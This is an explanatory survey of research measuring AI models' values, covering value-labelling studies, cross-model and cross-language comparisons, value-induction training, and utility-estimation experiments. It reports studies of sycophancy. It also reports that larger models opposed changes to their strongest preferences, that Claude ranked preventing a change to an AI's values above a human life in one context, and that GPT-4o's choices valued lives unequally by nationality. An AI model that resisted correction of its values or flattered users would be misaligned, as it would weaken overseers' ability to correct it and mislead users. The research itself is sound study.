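A label shows that a value is present in a reply, but not that the reply serves it well. For example, an annotator that sees only the transcript might label a careful-looking answer "accuracy" even if the answer is wrong.

*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) started from the failures of a career-advice chatbot, built on OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a European public employment service launched in early 2024. The researchers had logs of 16,908 sessions from February and March of that year. Many users were only testing the chatbot, for instance by asking it how to make lasagne, so the researchers filtered the sessions and then chose 187 in which users had disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness or money problems. Unlike in Anthropic's study, people read the conversations, and they coded all 593 of the chatbot's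 replies.

They found 32 kinds of failure and grouped them under nine values: truthfulness, helpfulness, constructiveness, courtesy, prudence, sensitivity, attentivity, clarity and coherence. Failures of attentivity, or keeping track of what the user had said, were the most common and affected 25.8% of the replies. For example, the chatbot suggested teaching to a user who had said they no longer wanted to teach. Failures of clarity were the least common, at 6.1%.

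The two methods can classify the same sentence differently. When the chatbot wrote "It's never too late!", Huang and colleagues' annotator might have listed "encouragement". Motnikar and colleagues counted it as overoptimism, a failure of constructiveness, because false hope can hurt someone looking for work. Their approach is closer to what a user of the service needs to know, but it takes far more work. It can also miss values that the chatbot always respected, because the researchers built their list by looking for faults. They coded separate parts of the data and settled doubtful cases by discussion, so this study has no measure of agreement either.

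Helpfulness and clarity are on both lists, although the models came from different companies. This weakly supports the view that such values belong to the role of an assistant more than to Claude in particular. The support is weak because Motnikar and colleagues listed what a good career adviser should do, not what the chatbot tended to express.

### Access for outside researchers

Anthropic has published the taxonomy and the frequency of each value. Other researchers have used the taxonomy to tag debates and write test scenarios, but they can't repeat the extraction because the conversations are private.

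In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot that partly changes this. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat. Anthropic then ran them on its own data and gave the groups the totals and descriptions of clusters, but no conversations. Anthropic believes this is the first time outside researchers have run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

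Anthropic says it could review the results only for privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each project. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading. The three groups were free to publish findings inconvenient for the company.

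This arrangement would let outsiders test whether Huang and colleagues' results depend on their prompt. They could, for example, drop the instruction about helping users, or apply the same rule to Claude and to its users. They still couldn't check a label against the conversation it came from, and the annotator would still be Claude. For now, other annotators are easier to test on WildChat, where anyone can read the conversations and compare the labels that different models and people give them.

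## How expressed values change with task, user, model and language

Helpfulness is the value Claude expresses most often, largely because it appears in every kind of conversation. Researchers therefore can't learn much from the overall ranking about how Claude handles a particular request. They have to compare conversations about relationships with all the others to find out what Claude emphasises when someone asks about a marriage.

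### Values that stand out in a task

Huang and colleagues made such comparisons with the adjusted Pearson residual. It measures how far a count is from the number expected if the value and the task had nothing to do with each other:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Here O is the number of conversations that have both the value and the task, E is the expected number, p is the share of conversations with the value, and q is the share with the task.

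Suppose there are 300,000 conversations. The annotator finds "patience" in 1% of them, and 2% (6,000) are about raising children. If the two were unrelated, 1% of those 6,000 conversations, or 60, would contain the label. The actual number is 150, so

r = (150 − 60) / √(60 × 0.99 × 0.98) = 90 / 7.63 = 11.8

When a value and a task are unrelated, there is a 5% chance that r falls outside ±1.96. Testing all 3,307 values against one task at that level would produce about 165 false positives. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the 5% by 3,307, which raises the threshold to 4.33, and the link between patience and parenting would still easily exceed it.

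The residual depends on the number of conversations as well as the size of the effect, so a small effect can produce a large residual. With the same percentages but only 30,000 conversations, the counts would be 15 and 6, and the residual would be 3.7, below the threshold. Common values also need a smaller relative increase to reach a high residual. A value found in 10% of the 300,000 conversations would score 7.8 if it appeared in 780 parenting conversations instead of the expected 600, an increase of 30%. A value found in 0.1% would score 7.4 if it appeared in 24 instead of 6, four times the expected number.

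Huang and colleagues use residuals to compare how strongly values are tied to tasks, writing that "historical accuracy" is more strongly tied to discussions of controversial historical events (24.55) than "creative collaboration" is to writing science fiction (20.73). Both links are clearly not due to chance, but we can't tell from the two numbers which task changes Claude's replies more.

In relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were among the most over-represented values. "Human agency" stood out in discussions of technology ethics, "intellectual humility" in conversations about AI consciousness, and "ethical marketing" in advertising copy for beauty products.

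The link between "historical accuracy" and conversations about history is not very informative, because that value could hardly come up elsewhere. The result for "healthy boundaries" is more informative, because advice about a difficult relative could just as well stress loyalty, forgiveness or patience. An assistant that tends to talk about boundaries in families might make it easier for the woman with the job offer to leave than one that talks about duty.

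The researchers also looked for values that vary little between tasks by dividing the standard deviation of each value's frequency by its mean. Transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42) had the lowest ratios. Even for these three, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so they are steady only compared with the other values.

### How Claude responds to users' values

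Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified how the assistant responded to users' values in the 64.3% of subjective conversations where users stated or strongly implied them.

| Response to the user's values | Share of all subjective conversations | Share of those with user values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
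| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The paper gives only the first column. Those figures add up to 64.3%, so they must be shares of the whole sample, although the paper's wording could suggest that they are shares of conversations with user values. Dividing them by 0.643 gives the second column. When users expressed values, Claude supported those values about two thirds of the time.

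Strong support was most typical when users valued things like community building, often in requests for personal or expressive writing. Reframing, or acknowledging a concern while offering another way to look at it, was most typical in conversations about mental health and relationships. Users in these conversations often valued self-improvement or physical attractiveness, and Claude tended to respond with "emotional validation". Strong resistance was associated with users valuing "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", mostly when they wanted harmful or explicit content.

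Claude can respond to the same value in opposite ways. "Creative freedom" was over-represented in both strong support and strong resistance, presumably because people invoke it when planning a more fulfilling career as well as when asking for violent fiction. Claude also tended to resist "financial gain", though this may not reflect hostility to making money. Many of these users may have been asking about bets, since the odds of mild resistance were 490 times as high when Claude expressed "responsible gambling".

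Reviewers agreed with the classifier's choice of response type in 90% of the 80 conversations they checked, less often than they agreed with the lists of values. They had the most difficulty with degrees of support and resistance. The classifier also chose "strong support" too often when users asked for persuasive texts, such as social media posts, where the task is to argue for the user's values. The 28.2% is therefore probably somewhat too high as a measure of how often Claude backs its users' views.

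The classifier is instructed to label any conversation in which the assistant refuses or declines to answer as "strong resistance". But it labelled the conversation about currency trading "neutral acknowledgment", even though the assistant twice declined to give the answer the user wanted. That label describes the conversation sensibly, but it doesn't follow the instructions.

Claude stated its values more often when it disagreed. The annotator found at least one openly stated value in 91.4% of conversations with strong resistance, compared with 59.2% of those with strong support. Huang and colleagues suggest that resistance may reveal the model's core priorities more clearly. That is possible, but a refusal nearly always comes with a reason, and the stated reason may not be what produced the refusal.

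### Mirroring

Claude often expresses the same value as the user, which Huang and colleagues call mirroring. For the job offer, "family bonds" would count as mirrored because it is in both lists. The researchers measured mirroring in a second sample of 641,900 subjective conversations.

In conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude mirrored a value in 20.1% of those with support, 15.3% with reframing, 9.2% with mild resistance and 1.2% with strong resistance. The last figure is low almost by definition, since a reply counts as strong resistance if it promotes opposing values or refuses. The paper also reports 0.0% for neutral acknowledgment. This is hard to believe and may be a processing error, because common labels such as "clarity" should sometimes match by accident in a sample this large.

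However, accidental matches can't explain the 20.1%. If Claude ignored what users said, six of the most common user values would produce matches in only about 3% of conversations where users expressed values, based on the frequencies in the main sample.

Claude mirrored professionalism more often than any other value, but authenticity increased more relative to its usual rate when users shared the value. When users valued professionalism, Claude expressed it in 69.1% of conversations, about three times its rate of 22.9% across all conversations. When users valued authenticity, Claude expressed it in about 43% of conversations, about seven times its overall rate of 6.0%.

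Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. Much of the mirroring looks harmless. Apart from professionalism, the most mirrored values include objectivity, academic integrity and patient autonomy, and a model should give an objective summary when a user asks for one.

The counts don't separate questions whose answers should depend on the user's values from those whose answers shouldn't, so they can't settle the matter. If the woman says that family comes first, the advice can reasonably give family more weight, since the decision is hers. If she asks whether her application letter is good, her values shouldn't change the verdict. A direct test would ask the model the same question with different stated user values and check whether its factual claims and judgments of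 quality change.

### Why comparing models is difficult

The 2025 study also compared the older Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of conversations, compared with about 28% for the Sonnet models. It also strongly resisted users' values more often, in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% and 2.1% for the Sonnet models. Huang and colleagues describe Opus as more "values-laden".

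But people used Opus for different things. Its two most common tasks were academic papers and creative writing, where values come up more than in software work. The researchers therefore compared the models on two similar groups of tasks and concluded that the difference persisted.

The difference between Opus and the other models persisted only in part within individual tasks. In creative writing, Opus gave strong support more often (58.7%, against 40.2% in the main sample and 37.2% for 3.7 Sonnet) but showed strong resistance slightly less often (7.9%, against 9.4% and 10.5%). In software development, it showed both strong support and strong resistance less often than the others. Its high overall rate of resistance must therefore come from other tasks, or from differences in what people asked.

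### Reducing 339 values to four axes

A later study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), used a sample designed for comparing models and languages. The sample contains 309,815 subjective conversations, divided equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 for each combination of model and language.

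The researchers merged the 3,307 labels from the first study into 339 by hand. Claude then marked each label as present or absent in every conversation. The fixed list avoids the free labels' problem with synonyms.

Comparing 339 values one at a time would still be unwieldy, so Anthropic used dimensionality reduction, which replaces many measurements with a few that preserve as much of their variation as possible. Here is a small example with six conversations and four values, where 1 means present:

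| Conversation | Warmth | Encouragement | Accuracy | Rigour | Position on axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Warmth and encouragement usually occur together, and so do accuracy and rigour. Each conversation can therefore be placed on a single axis by adding the first two values and subtracting the other two. This position is enough to reconstruct conversations 1 to 4 exactly, but for conversations 5 and 6 the best guess for every entry is the average, 0.5.

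Each of the 24 entries is 0.5 from its column's average, so the total squared variation is 24 × 0.25 = 6. The eight entries that the axis can't reconstruct account for 8 × 0.25 = 2. The axis therefore explains 4/6, or 67%, of the variation.

Anthropic's four axes explain 15% of the variation in the values Claude expresses. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that this is 15% of the variation left after the researchers adjusted for task, topic and the user's values. If the 339 value labels were unrelated and varied equally, four axes would explain just over 1%. The axes still leave most of the variation unexplained, and two conversations with identical positions on all four can express quite different values.

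The researchers named the axes after the values at each end:

- deference (accommodation, respect for preferences) and caution (responsible guidance, harm reduction)
- warmth (positive framing, encouragement) and rigour (accuracy, transparency)
- depth (nuance, critical thinking) and brevity (brevity, compliance)
- candour (honesty, intellectual humility) and execution (results orientation, optimisation)

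The axes overlap more than their names suggest. Transparency, for example, contributes strongly to both rigour and candour, and accommodation to both deference and brevity. According to The Decoder, only the first two axes have real opposites at their ends. Depth and brevity could occur in the same conversation, as could candour and execution, so a position near the middle of those axes may mean that Claude expressed both or neither.

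### Small differences between models

Anthropic reports each model's average position in standard deviations from the average of all conversations:

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 deference | 0.09 deference | 0.24 caution |
| Warmth or rigour | 0.17 warmth | 0.10 rigour | about 0.07 rigour (calculated) |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 brevity | 0.08 brevity | 0.23 depth |

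On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution. The 0.07 is calculated from the other two values in its row, because the three averages should sum to zero when each model supplies a third of the sample. By this calculation, Opus 4.6 is the most rigorous of the three, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous.

The largest gap in the table, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. A difference of this size could matter across millions of conversations, though it is too small to identify the model from one.

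In its replies, Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, joked and offered comfort. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks unprompted and criticised users' work, while Opus 4.6 got straight to the point. Anthropic notes that these profiles match how its staff and users perceive the models, and takes this as a sign that the method measures real differences between them. The Decoder points out that agreement with the company's own descriptions isn't an independent check. Sonnet 4.6 also labelled all three models' conversations, including its own.

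### Differences between languages

Claude's expressed values differed most between languages on warmth and rigour, and on candour and execution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite, joked more and praised the user's ideas more. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential and brief in Arabic, most cautious and thorough in English, most candid in Dutch, and most focused on execution in Indonesian.

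Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and might come away with different impressions of how good it is. If the Hindi reply is only more polite, it does little harm, but if it omits a serious flaw, the user is worse off. Both replies would look warmer and less rigorous on the axes, so the axes can't be used to tell them apart.

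The annotator might also judge similar responses differently depending on their language. For example, a polite form that is ordinary in one language might seem warm to an annotator used to another. The researchers checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but they couldn't rule out remaining bias. Questionnaire scores also change with language, which makes it less likely that the annotator created all of the differences between languages.

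Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. Some languages have much less training text than others, and the kind of text varies. If most of the text in a language is professional writing, for instance, a model may pick up its tone. Speakers of different languages also expect different manners from an adviser.

It is also unclear how much of the variation developers should remove. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its models to be honest, thoughtful and caring as well as exceptionally helpful. Both warmth and rigour fit that description, and the document doesn't specify how the balance between them should vary across languages.

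### What the controls do

People may use Claude for different purposes in different languages, which can make its expressed values differ between languages even if it treats them the same way. Suppose 40% of Hindi conversations and 20% of Russian ones ask for personal advice, and the rest are about work. Suppose Claude expresses warmth in 60% of advice conversations and 20% of work conversations in both languages. Claude would then express warmth in 36% of Hindi conversations (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20) but only 28% of Russian ones (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20). Comparing advice with advice and work with work would remove this eight-point gap.

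Anthropic controlled for task, topic and the values that users expressed, so its results are much better evidence of a difference in Claude's behaviour than raw percentages. But users can differ in ways that these categories miss. For example, a frightened graduate and a manager who wants a quick list of risks may both ask for career advice about a job abroad and mention family. Anthropic says that age, profession, region and tone might still affect the results. People also choose which model to use, and those who choose Opus may bring harder problems of the same kind.

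Controlling for users' values could remove part of a real difference. A warm first reply may encourage someone to talk about feelings and relationships, and the annotator would then list those as the user's values. Adjusting for them would make the model look less warm than it was.

Researchers could compare models and languages more cleanly by sending every model the same opening messages, carefully translated into each language. This would hold the request constant but lose the later turns in which real users react to the model's replies.

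### Training a model towards a value

Developers can also change which values a model expresses, and an experiment shows this more directly than a comparison between finished models. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models towards each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy and humour, as well as deception and violence as a safety test.

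The researchers started with public datasets in which every request has two replies, one of which a person or a model preferred. They used a small Mistral model to list the values in each reply, following Huang and colleagues' method. To build the honesty dataset, they kept the pairs in which only one reply was labeled "honesty" and treated that reply as the better one, even if the original judge had preferred the other. They then trained the models to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one.

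The trained models responded to 6,360 writing requests from IssueBench, and the same Mistral model listed the values in their replies. The researchers also tested a system prompt that told the model to express the value. These are the average shares of replies that contained the target value:

| | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models (3) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
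| Instruction-tuned models (5) | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

In the instruction-tuned models, the prompt caused most of the change in expressed values, and training alone had little effect. The prompt had no effect on base models until they had been trained. At least in small open models, a single line in a system prompt can therefore change expressed values far more than the differences between Claude models would suggest.

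More training data on a value didn't always make it appear more often. With the default settings and both methods combined, justice appeared in about 50% of replies after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. The test may explain part of the difference, since justice is more relevant than curiosity to a request to write about fascism or the environment.

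Models trained and prompted to express one value also expressed others. Those aimed at creativity also expressed innovation, and those aimed at justice also expressed fairness, though some of these pairs may be two names for the same value. Instruction-tuned models aimed at deception mostly expressed transparency and accountability instead, probably because their earlier safety training prevailed.

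One weakness of the design is that the same Mistral model chose the training examples and measured the outcome. A model could learn to write whatever the Mistral model labels as honesty, such as announcing that it will be frank, without becoming more honest. People who checked the training examples agreed with the labels 77% of the time on average, but only 38% of the time for empathy. There is some evidence that doesn't rely on the Mistral model, since instruction-tuned models trained towards honesty did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions.

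Arora and colleagues also found unintended effects. Models trained toward empathy, honesty or legality refused harmful requests more often, and those trained toward violence or deception refused less often. Training toward creativity lowered refusals even more than training toward violence. Training toward any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic in tone and more inclined to validate the user, which the researchers connect with sycophancy. Since this happened with every value, the cause may be the shared training data rather than the values themselves. Training a model on randomly chosen pairs from the same data would help test this.

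## Estimating utilities from choices between outcomes

Counts of expressed values show which considerations a model mentions, but not which it would prioritize if it could serve only one. Utility studies try to measure these priorities directly. They have the model choose between the two outcomes in each of thousands of pairs, then compute a utility for each outcome from those choices.

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and some AI systems gaining citizenship in Japan. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

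### From choices to utilities

The researchers present two outcomes to the model as observations about the world and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only "A" or "B". They ask each question ten times, then reverse the order of the outcomes and ask it ten more times.

Suppose the model is asked ten times in each order whether it prefers that the woman with the job offer "stays near her family on her present salary" or "takes the job and sees her family twice a year". If it picks staying nine times when that option comes first and eight times when it comes second, it has preferred staying in 17 of 20 answers, or 85%.

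To turn such percentages into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

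where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If staying has a mean of 1, taking the job has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the probability of picking staying is Φ(1/√1), or 0.84. This is close to the 85% in the example. If the variance for taking the job were 3.5, the probability would fall to Φ(1/2), or 0.69, because the model's answers about the job would be less consistent.

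A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the choices at once. These estimates also predict choices that the researchers never asked the model to make. If a third outcome, "she turns down the job and moves abroad alone", has a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.5, the model should choose staying over it with a probability of Φ(2), or 0.98.

Only the differences between utilities matter. Adding 5 to every mean would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a utility of 0 doesn't mean that the model is neutral about an outcome.

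With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would require almost 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore start with a random selection of pairs. They then concentrate on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and on outcomes that have appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice between them is harder to predict.

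### What coherence means

A model's preferences are coherent, in this sense, if its choices fit together well enough for one set of utilities to represent them. Mazeika and colleagues tested several aspects of coherence and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Property | What they measured | Change as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How consistently the model picks the same outcome in a pair, in both orders | Rises |
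| Transitivity | How often three outcomes form a cycle | Falls, to below 1% in the largest models |
| Fit | How well the utilities predict choices left out of the fitting | Rises |
| Expected utility | The gap between the utility of a lottery and the average utility of its prizes | Shrinks |

A cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. A rate below 1% therefore shows that the choices are far from random.

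For the lottery test, suppose receiving $100 has a utility of 0.8 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0. A 50% chance of $100 should then have a utility of 0.4. If the utility estimated from the model's choices is 0.6, the gap is 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues also used lotteries without stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps on these lotteries too, with a correlation of −0.68 between capability and gap size.

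The link with capability may be partly due to the test format. MMLU and the preference questions both require the model to pick a letter, so a small model that favours "A" regardless of the question would do badly on both. The range of outcomes also affects the fit. A list with outcomes as different as parrots and asteroids contains many easy pairs, which a model can get right without precisely ranking the outcomes in between.

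### How many lives for one?

To find out how a model trades one good against another, Mazeika and colleagues estimate the utility of different amounts of each good and fit a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here *N* is the amount of a good, such as the number of lives saved in a country, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope *a* measures how strongly the model's utility depends on *N*, and *b* is the utility of a single unit. The exchange rate is the number of units of one good that has the same utility as a given number of units of another.

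Suppose a model's curves have a slope of 0.5 for both countries, with *b* = 1.15 for Japan and *b* = 0 for the United States. One Japanese life has a utility of 1.15. To find the equivalent number of American lives, we solve

0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15

N = e^(1.15/0.5) = e^2.3 ≈ 10

This model would therefore trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, which is roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

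A weak preference can also produce a ten-to-one exchange rate. If the slope were 0.1 and the gap between the countries 0.23, the rate would still be e^(0.23/0.1), or about 10. With variances of 0.5, a model with the first pair of curves would save one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time, while a model with the second pair would do so 59% of the time. The second model's rate is high mainly because the model hardly responds to the number of lives. A high rate can therefore reflect a bias between countries, a weak response to numbers, or both.

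Small errors in the utilities also produce large errors in the rate. With a slope of 0.1, raising the gap from 0.23 to 0.30 doubles the rate from 10 to 20. If the two countries have different slopes, the rate changes with the number of lives at stake.

### Findings from 2025

GPT-4o's choices implied a higher value for lives in Pakistan than in China, and for lives in China than in the United States. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an independent follow-up by Arctotherium that uses a similar method, cites the original study's rate of about 20 American lives for one Nigerian life. The original study's ranking of 11 countries had Nigeria first, four European countries near the bottom, and the United States last. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and a higher value for its own wellbeing than for that of a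 middle-class American.

The researchers then estimated utilities for 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as individual politicians. They reduced all the utilities to two axes and found that most models were close together, on the same side as left-wing politicians. This agrees with the results of the political tests, though Llama's answers may not match the politicians' real views.

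More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. They suggest that the models learn similar values from overlapping training text. But part of the increase in similarity could come from models answering less randomly. If two small models had the same underlying ranking but often answered at random, their measured utilities would differ. Those utilities would become more similar as the models' answers became more reliable, even if the underlying ranking stayed the same.

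Larger models tended to give low utility to gaining power by force. They were also more opposed to future changes that would reverse their strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues note that this opposition doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Changing a model's utilities

If a model has undesirable utilities, developers might try to replace them. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility control and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used a simulated citizens' assembly as the target. They took profiles from US census data, assigned each to the Democrats or the Republicans, and had Llama 3.3 70B vote as six of these citizens on every question.

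They then trained the small model to match the votes. If four of the six citizens preferred x, the training pushed the model towards giving x a probability of 67%. The training also kept the model's internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the majority of the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its policy utilities also moved away from the left-wing cluster. The method clearly changes answers to this kind of question, but it is less clear how far the change extends. The training and test questions used the same 373 outcomes, so most test questions probably paired outcomes that the model had already seen in other combinations. The assembly's votes were one language model's guesses about how Americans would vote, so a real assembly might have chosen differently.

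### Newer models

Utilities also fit the choices of newer models well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used one list of policies and three lists of lives saved, which varied by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and list. Each list contains only one kind of outcome, so easy comparisons between very different kinds can't explain the good fit.

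Wang and colleagues required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, and also found that more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. They measured capability with a broader index than MMLU because many current models score near the top of MMLU. Their findings make it less likely that the trend in the 2025 study came only from the multiple-choice format or from hypothetical questions.

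Their results on convergence are more mixed. When models chose which questions to answer, the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. When they chose between work tasks from different industries, it was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models hardly agreed.

### When the model can decline to choose

A forced choice produces an apparent preference even if the model has none. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether this explains the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders and using the same temperature as the original study. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with the option "No preference", it chose that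 option in 100% of comparisons.

Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely a product of the question format. Their other experiments support this. When five models compared job application letters expressing opposite cultural values, asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny valuing one nationality over another when asked directly, and they argue that its choices reveal a bias that the denial hides. Both results can be true, just as an official may sincerely say that all applicants are equal but always give the last place to someone from the same country. The pattern still matters to the applicants. If GPT-4o had been choosing at random, the four-point scale should have produced roughly equal scores for all the countries.

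The retest shows that GPT-4o doesn't express the bias when it can avoid choosing, but it doesn't establish what the exchange rate would be, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't fit curves to different numbers of lives. A stronger test would offer "No preference" while varying the numbers. A model that values all lives equally should then choose to save ten Americans over five Japanese instead of answering "No preference".

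### Order effects and indifference

Models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, as they do in questionnaires. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it picked "A" in both orders. It always took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so it followed the letter only when the two options were close in value. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as choosing each outcome 50% of the time, and the researchers found that utilities fit the choices much better after this step.

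The better fit is weak evidence for indifference, because averaging would also improve the fit if the letter bias had nothing to do with indifference. The car example is more convincing, but the model might still slightly prefer one option and have a letter bias strong enough to hide that preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a condition that can help separate a preference from a letter bias, which is that two labels for the same alternative should get the same probability. If a researcher offers $3,000 as both "A" and "B" and the model picks "A" 90% of the time, the 40 percentage points above 50% measure the letter bias, because the options are identical.

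Averaging can also make a real preference look weaker than it is. Wang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the position bias separately. In a simplified version of their model,

P(choosing the first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + α))

where *d* is the utility of the first option minus that of the second, and α is the bias towards whatever comes first. If x is better than y by 1 and α is 2, the model picks x 95% of the time when it comes first but only 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%. Without the bias, the model would have picked x 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several of their models, so this correction can matter in practice.

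### Wording and context

Small changes in wording had little effect on the overall utilities in the 2025 study. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, introduced typos, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long extracts from programming work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

But a high correlation over a varied list can hide changes within one part of it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 50 outcomes from six areas, including money, animals and human lives. Five models chose between the outcomes with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before answering.

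Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For lives in different parts of the world, the correlation fell as low as 0.42 for the Qwen model but stayed at or above 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlation across all outcomes may be high partly because some comparisons are easy, since every context would probably rank preventing a death above receiving a dollar. The finding that alarmed people in 2025 was about how models ranked lives against each other.

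Claude had a different weakness. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing the death of one person from a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. Testing the model only without a context would not have revealed this.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 for the typical pair of outcomes. They calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Mazeika and colleagues instead calculated how many units of one good match another, such as ten American lives for one Japanese life. The factor of 2.47 compares the highest of five values with the lowest, which makes the variation look larger than it does between two contexts, where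 the typical factor was 1.55. Some of that variation would occur even if the researchers repeated the same context, because the models' answers vary.

The question is also ambiguous because it asks which "implied" state of the world the model prefers. News that doctors saved 100 people in a country might imply that an epidemic had broken out there. A model could dislike that news without valuing those people less.

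### Stronger and weaker versions of an outcome

A model with coherent values should also favor an outcome more when it improves and less when it worsens. If it prefers a new law on free speech to receiving $10,000, it should still prefer the law when the law protects speech more strongly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with 100 outcomes from the 2025 study. They made a "ladder" of seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes.

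A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a model that chose the seven versions, from worst to best, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time would pass, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%. On average, the models passed only 59.5% of comparisons, even though they almost always ranked the versions correctly when comparing them directly.

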